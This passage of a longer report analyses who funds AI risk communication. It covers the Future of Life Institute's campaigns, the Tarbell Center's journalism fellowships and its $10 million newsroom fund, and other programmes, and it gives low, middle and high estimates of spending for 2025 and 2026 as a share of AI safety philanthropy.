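FLI planned a larger campaign for 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That sum is more than FLI spent on all its marketing in 2025, and would fund the Accelerator for over six years at the planned rate. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that $1.2 million would go to television, streaming and online advertisements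 in North Carolina, where FLI wanted to persuade state lawmakers to regulate the AI industry.

One advertisement praises the hands that built America and argues that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". The passage FLI quoted from it does not mention human extinction. FLI's announcement is also mostly about jobs, children and family life. That emphasis is probably sensible if the public ranks extinction below those worries, as the Seismic Foundation's research suggests. In *Protect what's human*, Combs (2026) described the campaign as an "advertising blitz against AI". In FLI's announcement, Aguirre called it "pro-human" and denied that it was anti-technology.

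In March FLI and its allies published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles whose measures included criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). To show public support, Future of Life Institute (2026) published polling in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would disagree with that sentence, so the figure is weak evidence of support for the specific measures. FLI later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a one-day assembly. The Future of Life Institute Newsletter also reported a new hub for AI litigation and a brief FLI had filed in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

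FLI pays other groups to campaign as well. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* program offered up to $5 million in 2025, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. It suggested ideas such as large protests and social media campaigns that would "engage influencers and millions of users". FLI funded work with trade unions, parents, Buddhists and students, and a project to make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. It said it was unlikely to fund projects that dismissed the risks of uncontrollable AI or were overly partisan.

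Projects could run for up to three years, but FLI committed only the first year's money and made the rest depend on satisfactory progress. FLI itself no longer faces this kind of renewal decision.

### Advocate, funder and publisher

Some of FLI's opponents have a large stake in the outcome. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has since started his own AI super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Other critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that FLI's warnings will slow innovation and help China. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field and weakened policy responses, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

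The objection most relevant to independence is that FLI is an advocate, funder and publisher at once, and also grades AI companies in its own AI Safety Index. Suppose a woman in Michigan sees a television advertisement about AI replacing workers, then a TikTok video about the companies' poor safety grades, and then hears from a parents' group she belongs to that the state should act. She might think three separate sources had reached the same conclusion, when FLI could have paid for all three and produced the grades. Even if every speaker were sincere and every fact correct, she would have less independent evidence than she thought.

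FLI replies that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those it would refuse. It says its staff develop its positions from the latest science and its board makes sure those positions fit its mission. It also presents the 2026 advertising as a response to the industry's political spending, which it says is drowning out ordinary Americans. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, points out that people who agree on little else, from Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders, have endorsed its principles.

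That is a good answer to the claim that Buterin or an AI company dictates FLI's views, but it doesn't address FLI's influence over the people it pays. Campaign groups commonly publish their own material and fund their allies, and an advertisement or podcast under FLI's name misleads nobody about its source. Criticism of FLI's influence is stronger where its involvement is less visible, as with a storyteller who has taken advice from the AI Narrative Project. For the Accelerator, FLI could answer much of this criticism by publishing the agreement that creators sign.

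## Journalism fellowships and newsroom grants

The Tarbell Center pays for reporters who work inside established newsrooms, under editors who don't answer to it, whereas the Future of Life Institute pays mostly for media made by itself, its allies or independent creators. On an early fundraising page, the Tarbell Center said it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories about AI by 2029 and to grow to about the size of the Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that supports reporting around the world. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, the target was 10,000 stories by 2030.

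Tarbell thinks it can have a large effect because so few reporters cover AI. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a forum post by a Tarbell employee writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that a colleague, Shakeel Hashim, made in early 2025. Hashim estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 more covered it part-time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. If that is right, the 16 fellows who started that year increased the full-time number by four-fifths. Hashim's estimate may well be too low, but even if the true number was 100, one nonprofit was training and paying a noticeable share of full-time AI reporters.

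### From application to newsroom

Applications for the fellowship starting in June 2027 closed on 22 November 2026. According to the Tarbell Center, applicants take a work test, interview with Tarbell and then interview with newsrooms, and the process ends in late March. Tarbell therefore decides which applicants the newsrooms meet, and a newsroom can presumably turn down any of them. Fellows also have some say in where they go.

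Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. People can agree more easily on what makes a good reporter than on what counts as understanding AI. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, an advert on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Tarbell Center said the ideal applicants were "thinking deeply" about what transformative AI would mean and hoped to make journalism their career. It welcomed a background in reporting, AI governance or technical research but required none of them. Reporters who dismiss transformative AI as marketing could apply, but they were less likely to read that forum.

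In its appeal on Manifund, Tarbell also said newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency partly because journalists doubted that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or pose risks to society as a whole. It attributed this scepticism largely to how few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence. An assessor who believes that could, in good faith, mark a sceptic down for poor understanding without thinking about ideology.

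Readers raised the same worry in response to the Tarbell employee's post, which had complained that many outlets treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. One commenter said it would be a huge mistake to make support for journalism depend on views like this, and that shutting out sceptics would make the coverage less accurate. The employee called this "really fair pushback" and agreed that sceptical coverage was legitimate, but still thought that most articles either accepted the companies' claims or dismissed them without examining the best arguments on each side. A programme could correct that fault by hiring both well-informed sceptics and well-informed believers. Tarbell's published criteria allow this but don't require it.

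The Tarbell fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. Tarbell planned to take 20 in 2026, including five senior fellows. The fellowship's advertised pay has also risen.

| Cohort | Fellows | Pay | Pay for senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | Up to $50,000 | – |
| 2025 | 16 | $50,000 | – |
| 2026 | 20 planned | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
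| 2027 | Selection under way | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

Senior fellows needed five years' experience for the 2026 cohort and need seven for the next one. The change probably helps independence a little, because a reporter with seven years of published work has a reputation to protect and could find another job, while a beginner may owe their whole career to the fellowship.

The 2027 fellows will begin with a nine-week, full-time remote course that includes guest lectures and graded assignments, then spend a week together at a summit. Tarbell chooses the curriculum and speakers, and it works with the fellows before any newsroom editor does. The course could help reporters read technical papers without relying on a company's press office. It also gives them contacts, and if most of the lecturers came from AI safety groups, the fellows would start work in September with more contacts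 in those groups than elsewhere.

The placement then runs from September to May. Tarbell pays the salary, and the host's editors assign and edit the stories. Tani reported in 2025 that *Time* had taken four fellows over several years and that The Verge treated its fellows largely like junior employees. Other hosts have included *The Guardian*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *South China Morning Post*. The work varies greatly by host. A fellow at *Lawfare*, which covers national security, writes long technical explainers, while one at The Information may chase breaking news.

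By September 2025, 42 per cent of those who had completed the full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. In its appeal on Manifund, Tarbell says that some of the rest freelance, some have taken "impactful roles outside of journalism", and some have stayed with their hosts for another 12 months at Tarbell's expense, but it doesn't give figures for each group. A newsroom can therefore have a reporter for nearly two years without paying the salary. Fellows who hope for an extension have a reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell while they report, even if nobody at Tarbell ever comments on a story.

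### What editors and researchers make of the fellows

Tani writes that many media organisations in financial trouble have found it hard to resist smart young reporters who want to cover one of the biggest stories of the decade. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs. Some allies of the AI industry accuse newsrooms of accepting free labour and favouring an ideology in return.

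People at several hosts told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows, and he didn't dispute this. He credited fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops" and noted that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that Tarbell's critics often associate with effective altruism. He still told editors to think twice about the outside pay, because public trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor, where Tani works, had employed a Tarbell fellow earlier that year. It ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, and Tani gives no reason.

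An editor might argue that readers can judge the funded articles for themselves, but the articles reveal less about a newsroom's priorities, because an editor can't use Tarbell's money to hire a courts reporter. If an outlet has lost ten reporters and gained one who covers AI, its coverage has shifted towards AI even if every story is fair. Many editors would have wanted that shift anyway, since AI was one of the few subjects on which newsrooms were trying to expand.

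Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Tarbell's appeal that several of the fellows had approached him for articles. He said they often asked better questions than their senior colleagues, though they often had less experience. According to Hobbhahn, they had read the paper they were asking about, pressed him on the limitations of the work, and made far fewer factual errors in their articles than he was used to. He added that by "better" he did not mean that they represented his opinion.

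His comment is useful evidence about accuracy, which a source is well placed to check. But he is one researcher in the field that Tarbell's donors support, and he was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation. He could also judge only the stories that fellows called him about, not the ones they decided against writing.

Other people in the field were less sure that Tarbell needed more money. Marcus Abramovitch, who compared the costs of AI safety channels, gave $7,500 but worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he had done few calculations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a review in Manifund's grants database that Tarbell had supported at least one person who went on to do good work. But he doubted that people who want to report on AI necessarily need fellowships, because he never runs short of tech reporting to write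 about.

### The two firewalls

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, describes two firewalls. According to Abu-Fadel, one separates donors from Tarbell's work and the other separates Tarbell from the news organisations that receive its money.

A donor who disliked a fellow's article would have to get past both firewalls. An official at Coefficient Giving could complain to Crosson, who is supposed to refuse to act on the complaint. If Crosson gave in, he would still have to persuade an editor at a newsroom such as *The Guardian*, who has promised him nothing and could report the attempt. The second firewall is probably stronger because it runs between separate institutions, and the newsroom could survive without the fellow. The first depends on Tarbell's willingness to refuse a funder that supplies nearly nine-tenths of its recorded income.

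Tarbell makes most of its important choices between the two firewalls. It selects and trains the fellows, names the subjects it wants to fund, and decides which newsrooms get money and whether to pay for a second year. Newsrooms' editorial rules don't cover those decisions.

The firewalls still have some value despite these limits. If a fellow finds that an AI safety group has misled the public, the firewalls let the host publish the story without asking Tarbell. They offer much less help to a sceptical applicant who never became a fellow, or to a newsroom whose proposal Tarbell turned down.

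Tarbell has shown that it will give up money to protect its reputation, at least when the amount is small. In September 2026 it returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, including the donation Hobbhahn had recommended, and said it would take no more funding that way. It did so because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud. The sum was about 0.1 per cent of Tarbell's recorded income, whereas returning Coefficient Giving's money would have forced it to close most of its programmes.

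### The $10 million fund

Until 2026, nearly all of Tarbell's support went to individual journalists. The institutional fund it announced in October 2026 supports organisations instead. Tarbell plans grants of $50,000 to $500,000 and may give several million dollars to selected projects. $10 million would pay for 20 grants of $500,000. Recipients can use the money to start a reporting team at an existing outlet, pay for an investigative unit or launch a new publication.

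Abu-Fadel compares the $10 million with about $400,000 that Tarbell committed over the previous four years. That figure can't include the fellows' pay, because 16 fellows at $50,000 each would have cost $800,000 in 2025 alone. It probably covers the small grants for reporting projects, which Tarbell put at $350,000 for 2025 in its appeal on Manifund. The increase is still very large. Tarbell had planned to give newsrooms $500,000 in 2026 as a pilot, and the first two grants from the new fund, both connected with NPR, total $730,000. The $10 million is well over a third of the total income Manifund's database records for Tarbell since 2022.

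*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities. They include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, and coverage of AI incidents, policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, developments in China, and the labour market. Tarbell also wants explainers and coverage of AI's "transformative potential". It leaves all editorial decisions to the newsrooms. Newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026.

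A newsroom could write very favourable stories about AI under several of these headings. The priorities on political influence are harder to interpret. Roush's list includes "lobbying and campaign financing", which could cover anybody's lobbying, including the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign for AI regulation. Abu-Fadel describes an interest in how AI companies and political groups aligned with them influence politics and regulation. A newspaper that wanted $200,000 to investigate the AI safety movement's lobbying would have a plausible application under Roush's wording but a weak one under Abu-Fadel's. If Tarbell funded such a project, that would be better evidence of its independence than any policy on its website.

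The fund's first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a programme about AI presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to host the technology podcast *Hard Fork* at *The New York Times*. Roose and Newton each own half of the company that makes the show, though NPR's name makes it sound like an ordinary public radio programme. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*, report that NPR distributes the show and sells the advertising. It comes out twice a week, mainly as video, and NPR plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. The $250,000 grant for NPR's "Power and Influence" desk supports a team of NPR's own reporters covering how AI intersects with politics and money.

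The difference affects the second firewall. At a newspaper, several layers of editors stand between Tarbell and a reporter, and most of them gain nothing personally from the grant. At *Machine Gods*, the people who decide what to say on air also own the business that benefits. They have other protection, since both were well known long before the grant, Newton has a separate publication, Platformer, and advertising should bring in money that doesn't come from Tarbell.

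Roose describes the programme's approach as "AI realism", meaning that it won't present AI as a path to either utopia or catastrophe. "We are not doomers," he told Flynn and Fischer, adding that they were not accelerationists either. The presenters announced this position before Tarbell made its grant public, so Tarbell's first large payment went to people who had openly declined to take the view of its most worried supporters. Roose also said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Roose has an interest in saying so, but he and Newton are among the few people who would know.

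The presenters and the funder seem to want the same audience. Newton said NPR appealed partly because it reaches people who help make policy in Washington, at a "critical time for AI policy and regulation". Tarbell has long argued that journalism matters because it keeps decision-makers informed. The presenters had chosen NPR for their own reasons, and Tarbell did not need to ask them to change anything.

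### *Transformer*

Tarbell publishes *Transformer* itself, so only one of the two firewalls there runs between separate organisations. The editor, Shakeel Hashim, is a former news editor at *The Economist* who joined Tarbell as a journalist in residence in 2024 and then took a permanent job running *Transformer*. In 2025 the publication had a staff of five and more than 6,000 subscribers, and was aiming for 40,000. Its intended readers were decision-makers in government and industry.

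Transformer holds that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon radically reshape society, and a chance that it could endanger society on a large scale, though it doesn't claim to know how likely either is. It covers AI "through that lens" but invites contributors and its own staff to disagree on anything beyond these core views. Because it states the views openly, readers who reject them at least know where the editors stand. A donor who shares them has little reason to interfere, since the publication has already adopted them and hires people to work within them.

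The publication bars staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover or holding funds that specialise in AI, but it allows broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly. The publication accepts no advertising or sponsorship, which keeps AI companies from becoming customers but also leaves it without advertising income to offset its reliance on Coefficient Giving.

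The rules are looser about friendships, which reporters do not have to disclose. Most publications probably follow the same rule in practice, and requiring reporters to list all their friends would be absurd. But in a field as small as AI safety, friendships could influence coverage more than owning shares would.

Tarbell promises *Transformer* editorial independence, and the publication says its work doesn't represent Tarbell's views. The promise is harder to enforce at *Transformer* than at a host newsroom. Bloomberg's editors could publish a fellow's story even if Tarbell tried to stop it, but *Transformer*'s editor would have to defy his own employer to do the same. He could resign and tell the public why, which would embarrass Tarbell badly.

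People in the AI safety movement value *Transformer* highly. One of them, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, called it "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community" in a comment on the Manifund appeal. Its journalists may find it awkward to investigate a movement that regards their publication as its own infrastructure.

### Other programmes

Donors with quite different worries about AI also pay for journalism, including through the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowships. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists for 2026–27, from countries including Jordan, Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia. Each gets up to $25,000 over ten months, along with training and mentoring. Most already have an outlet to write for, so the Center is funding their investigations rather than placing them in new jobs. The group can receive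 at most $225,000 in total, which is less than Tarbell gave to one NPR desk.

The fellows will investigate data centres and other physical infrastructure, surveillance, and the models governments use to make decisions. The Pulitzer Center accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Its programme is for reporting on AI's "real and current impact". A journalist who thought extinction was the most important part of the story might feel as out of place there as a sceptic would at Tarbell.

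For the first time, each Pulitzer fellow must also carry out an "impact plan" to bring their findings to affected communities and policymakers. The fellows attend workshops with civil society groups on working together to hold the people and companies behind AI accountable. The Center is proud that earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil and produced evidence for lawsuits. These activities are closer to campaigning than anything in Tarbell's published terms for fellows. An objection to Tarbell on the grounds that its donors want journalism to change policy would also apply to the Pulitzer Center, which asks the fellows themselves to help change it.

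The Center names six main funders, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, so it may depend less on any one of them than Tarbell does on Coefficient Giving. Some newsrooms work with both programmes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, for example, has hosted Tarbell fellows, and one of its reporters, Effie Webb, is now a Pulitzer fellow. An outlet with access to donors who disagree about AI can more easily refuse money from any one of them.

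Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, is another of the six funders and also runs its own scheme, Reporters in Residence. When a funder runs a residency itself, no organisation like Tarbell or the Pulitzer Center separates the donor from the journalist. That makes the source of the money easier to see but removes the first of Crosson's two firewalls.

Funders can also give money directly to a publication. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet whose columnists include Matthew Yglesias and Matt Bruenig. The Washington Examiner quotes the grant's stated purpose as "to support journalism on policies related to abundance, progress, and economic growth", which doesn't mention AI. The Argument has since published pieces on the right to sue AI companies and on ChatGPT's effect on learning, and a favourable review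 of a book that warns of human extinction.

Those articles would fit easily with the concerns of Open Philanthropy's AI programme, but the grant's stated terms don't indicate that anyone paid for them. An outlet that covers American policy would have found it hard to ignore AI in 2025. The grant was twice the usual maximum from Tarbell's new fund, and it went directly to The Argument, so any editorial firewall had to come from the outlet's own editors.

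## Estimating total spending on AI risk communication

Much of the uncertainty in estimates of spending on AI risk media comes from deciding which grants to count. For example, Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to The Argument could be included or left out, because its stated purpose doesn't mention AI. A reasonable middle estimate is about $8.5 million for 2025 and $16 million for 2026, but different choices could put the 2025 figure anywhere from $2 million to $26 million.

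### What the records miss

Grantmakers' own databases are the best place to start because they usually give an amount and a purpose for each grant, but they are incomplete. Coefficient Giving withholds a few grants, and under its old name it typically published no pages for contracts. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives total payments of $12.16 million, of which $1.41 million, or about 12 per cent, went to 52 grantees who had asked to be left out of the fund's public reports. By mid-2026 the fund had posted no grant updates since early 2024, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders.

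The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the amounts it recommends, which can differ from the amounts grantees receive. Up to $200,000 of the $783,000 it recommended for the Tarbell Center in 2025 depended on other people's donations.

US tax forms can reveal grants that a donor never announced. Charities file Form 990 each year, private foundations file Form 990-PF, and both forms list grants. But the forms come out late. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner looked for the Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell and found that the institute's latest return ran only through the end of 2023. The newspaper concluded that the gift came later, and Civic Tech Field Guide dates it to 2024.

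The forms also omit some donors. A public charity can keep its donors' names out of the published version, and a gift from a donor-advised fund appears under the name of the charity that holds the account. A donor who pays through a private company may not appear in the forms at all.

Recipients' own reports can fill some of these gaps, though often imprecisely. Tarbell, for example, reported receiving between $100,000 and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

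Trace, the Manifund database that supplied the Tarbell figures, combines more than 20 sources of these kinds. The database covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags and that some fund totals are guesses. The tags make media spending hard to search for. For example, Trace files SFF's 2026 grant to Tarbell under "Training pipelines" but a $100 donation to the same organisation under "Advocacy".

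Omitting funders from an estimate can reverse its trend. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of giving in effective altruism, reported that an apparent fall in funding became a rise after someone added several missing funders, mainly Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

### The Tarbell Center as a test

Manifund lists 17 grants to Tarbell from 11 funders, worth $25,993,457 in total. Five of the grants, worth $23,100,930, came from Coefficient Giving. Fox News reportedly put Coefficient Giving's contribution at just over $4.7 million, about $18.4 million less. Fox News covered Tarbell's donors on 4 August 2026 in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), which criticised newsrooms for not telling readers about them.

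Part of the difference could be a past Open Philanthropy grant that supported the Tarbell Fellowship through another nonprofit, Training for Good. Open Philanthropy's page for the grant gave the amount as $575,000, but Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* lists $999,000 and notes a change in February 2025. A search for "Tarbell Center" among the recipients would miss this grant, and a total that used the earlier amount would be $424,000 too low. The grant also paid some of Training for Good's other costs, so not all of it went to the fellowship. Even the full $999,000 would explain only about 5 per cent of the gap.

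The rest must come from much larger grants. If Fox's total included at least one of the five grants in Trace, the other $18.4 million came from at most four grants, so at least one of them was worth $4.6 million or more, nearly as much as Fox's whole total. The scale on Trace's chart of Tarbell's annual income runs to $20 million, which suggests that well over half of the money came in a single year.

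The most likely explanation is that Fox's total left out one or more large, recent grants. Coefficient Giving can take months to list a grant, and Trace imported Coefficient's list again on 25 August, three weeks after Fox's article. A large grant in 2026 would also help explain how Tarbell could promise newsrooms $10 million that October. This is an inference from the totals, and the dates of the five grants could confirm or refute it.

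Jaan Tallinn's contribution is easier to check. Trace lists three grants from him, totalling $2,110,000. SFF recommended $783,000 in 2025 and $807,000 in September 2026, which leaves $520,000 for the remaining grant. He probably made that grant in 2024, a year for which Civic Tech Field Guide also lists SFF as a funder.

Trace overcounts some donations and omits others. It still includes six small donations that add up to exactly $28,650, the sum Tarbell returned to Manifund in September 2026. It dates all six to June 2026, although Marius Hobbhahn had recommended his donation in September 2025. Trace omits seven funders listed in Civic Tech Field Guide, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants, even though it imports data from ACX Grants. The omitted gifts are probably small compared with Coefficient Giving's, but Civic Tech Field Guide doesn't list amounts.

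Even a perfect list of grants would be a poor guide to spending in a particular year. Dividing Trace's total by five gives $5.2 million a year, but in 2024 Tarbell had only seven fellows, whose pay came to at most $350,000. Multiplying the number of fellows by their pay gives a better idea of what donors funded that year.

### How totals go wrong

Regranting makes it easy to count money twice. Suppose Coefficient Giving gives Tarbell $480,000 and Tarbell passes it to *Machine Gods*. A database that adds both grants shows $960,000, but the programme has received only $480,000. Tallinn's money can also be counted twice if one list records it under his name and another under SFF's. The safest method is to count money only when it reaches the people who make the programme or article.

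Grants that run for several years distort annual totals. Open Philanthropy made its last listed grant to Rational Animations in February 2024, and it covered two years. Counting it all in 2024 would omit what the channel spent from it in 2025. Counting all of Tarbell's $10 million pledge in one year could cause a bigger error. Newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026, so they can't receive much more than the first $730,000 before the end of that year.

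General support grants usually pay for other work besides media. A grant to 80,000 Hours, for example, supports career advice as well as the channel *AI in Context*. Counting the whole grant as media spending would greatly overstate the total, but leaving it out would treat the channel as if it cost nothing.

Public records omit some grants. Rational Animations confirmed about $4.4 million in grants, 38 per cent more than the $3.18 million in listed grants from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The proportion from unlisted donors may be higher or lower for other recipients.

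The hardest part of estimating the total is deciding which grants count as communication. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving advertised for a programme officer to "help build the strategic communications capacity of the AI governance field". Grants for that purpose might pay for researchers' media training or a think tank's press officer. They could change what the public hears about AI even if they produced no videos or articles.

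It is also unclear what counts as AI risk. Campos and Schiff distinguish philanthropy on extreme AI risk from the AI ethics movement, which focuses more on issues such as bias and discrimination, though they note that the two overlap. The estimates exclude the Pulitzer Center's fellowships because they mostly concern AI ethics. Including them would add at most $225,000.

### Low, middle and high figures

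The low estimate includes only spending that has a published amount or pay rate and a clear link to media about AI. The middle estimate adds likely costs that nobody has published in full, along with half of FLI's spending on marketing and advertising. The high estimate counts all of FLI's marketing and advertising spending and adds campaign grants and The Argument's $1 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

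| | 2025 low | 2025 middle | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 middle | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | 1.15 | 2.30 | 3.45 | 2.08 | 4.53 | 7.03 |
| Rational Animations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 80,000 Hours videos | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Small grants and creator training | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The Argument | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
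| Allowance for unlisted money | 0 | 1.38 | 7.02 | 0 | 2.29 | 10.03 |
| FLI marketing and communications | 0 | 2.90 | 5.80 | 0 | 6.90 | 13.80 |
| FLI payments to creators | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| FLI grants for campaigns | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| **Total** | **2.10** | **8.50** | **26.04** | **2.21** | **16.42** | **40.06** |

Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 cost $800,000 at $50,000 each, and Tarbell planned another $350,000 in reporting grants, for a total of $1.15 million. The middle figure includes an assumed further $1.15 million for training, *Transformer* and Tarbell's own staff, and the high figure includes an assumed $2.3 million for them.

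The low estimate for 2026 uses the bottom of the advertised pay scales. Fifteen fellows at $60,000 and five senior fellows at $90,000 cost $1.35 million, and the two NPR grants add $730,000, for a total of $2.08 million. The middle estimate uses the midpoints of the scales, which gives $1.55 million, and adds another $350,000 in reporting grants. Doubling that $1.9 million to cover other costs and then adding the NPR grants gives $4.53 million. The high estimate uses the top of the scales and triples the subtotal instead of doubling it.

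These amounts are consistent with Tarbell's recorded income. Even the high figures total only $10.5 million over the two years. With the $9.27 million still to come from the new fund, the total is less than $20 million, well below the nearly $26 million in Trace.

For Rational Animations, the low and middle figures are half of Good Ventures' amount for the two-year grant, and the high figure is half of Open Philanthropy's larger amount. The grant ran out in early 2026, so the low figure for that year is zero, while the other two assume that donors kept giving at the same rate. The figures for 80,000 Hours assume one, four or eight videos a year at about $126,000 each.

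The small grants for 2025 are $60,000 for *Asterisk*'s AI blogging fellowship, a figure taken from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, and $8,000 for Michael Trazzi. The Frame Fellowship's organisers have published no budget, so the 2026 figures are based on an assumed cost for each of the 25 people in its two cohorts, $10,000 in the middle estimate and $20,000 in the high one. The allowance for unlisted money adds 38 per cent to the total of the rows above it in the middle estimate, the same percentage as the shortfall for Rational Animations, and doubles that total in the high estimate.

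The low estimate excludes FLI because its accounts don't separate programmes about AI from campaigning. The middle estimate includes half of FLI's marketing and communications spending in 2025. For 2026, it includes half of the sum of that 2025 spending and the $8 million ceiling of the "Protect What's Human" campaign. The high estimate includes the full amounts for both years, plus up to $5 million a year in grants for campaigns. Payments to creators are estimated at the Digital Media Accelerator's planned $100,000 a month, for half of 2025 in the middle estimate and for full years otherwise.

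The estimate depends most on how FLI's spending is counted. Leaving out its marketing would reduce the middle estimate for 2025 from $8.5 million to $5.6 million. Counting all of the marketing and the campaign grants would raise it to $16.4 million. Tripling Tarbell's documented costs instead of doubling them would add only about $1.6 million, including the larger allowance for unlisted money. For 2026, the same choices about FLI produce estimates from $9.5 million to $28.3 million.

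Counting Tarbell's whole pledge in 2026 would also have a large effect, adding $9.3 million to that year's middle figure, but it would be a timing error. People can reasonably disagree, however, about whether a television advertisement on AI and jobs belongs with podcasts and journalism. A researcher studying press independence might leave it out, but one measuring how much donors pay to influence public opinion would have to include it.

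A still broader definition could push the total above even the high estimate. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of all philanthropic money for AI safety paid for press officers, websites and public events, that would be about $27 million in 2025. Ordinary communications work across hundreds of grantees could easily cost more than all the funded videos and articles.

### Share of AI safety philanthropy

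The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The Bulletin omits Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Longview Philanthropy directed at least $60 million in 2025, SFF recommended $34 million and FLI gave $27 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned up to $100 million for 2026, more than triple its 2025 total, which was therefore at most about $33 million. The 2025 figures add up to about $550 million.

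Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy supports a total of roughly this size. The organization put climate giving at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million.

AI risk communication was therefore about 1.5 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 on the middle estimate, 0.4 per cent on the low estimate and 4.7 per cent on the high one. The total includes some money twice, because large funders also give to smaller ones, but correcting this would change the percentages only slightly.

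The 2026 total is more speculative. Longview's published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, a pace that would direct about $354 million over the full year. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, had announced about $130 million in grants. Adding $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $100 million from Macroscopic and about $30 million from SFF brings the total to roughly $1.6 billion. Communication would be 1 per cent of that on the middle estimate, and between 0.1 and 2.5 per cent on the others. Spending on communication may have nearly doubled while its share of the field's funding fell, because other grants grew faster.

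Research grants can be far larger than anything donors have given to a video channel. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026) lists a single $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025 for AI safety research and field-building. That is more than the high estimate for all AI risk communication that year. According to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a research organisation formed when the nonprofit Timaeus merged with another, Resolution. That grant would pay for nearly ten years of AI risk communication at the middle estimate for 2026.

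## Media operations of AI companies and their investors

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI regulation, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy. That is about one and a half times the middle estimate for all AI risk communication in 2026. AI companies and their investors also own shows, pay influencers and fund newsrooms. Their aims differ, however, and Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a group that favours regulation.

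### Owned media

Investors who own podcasts can publish their views without persuading another outlet to carry them. Andreessen Horowitz publishes its own essays and podcasts, and in 2023 its co-founder Marc Andreessen posted a "techno-optimist" manifesto on the firm's website, which argued that slowing AI down would cost lives. In 2025 the firm bought Turpentine, a network of technology podcasts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump on AI, co-hosts the *All-In* podcast.

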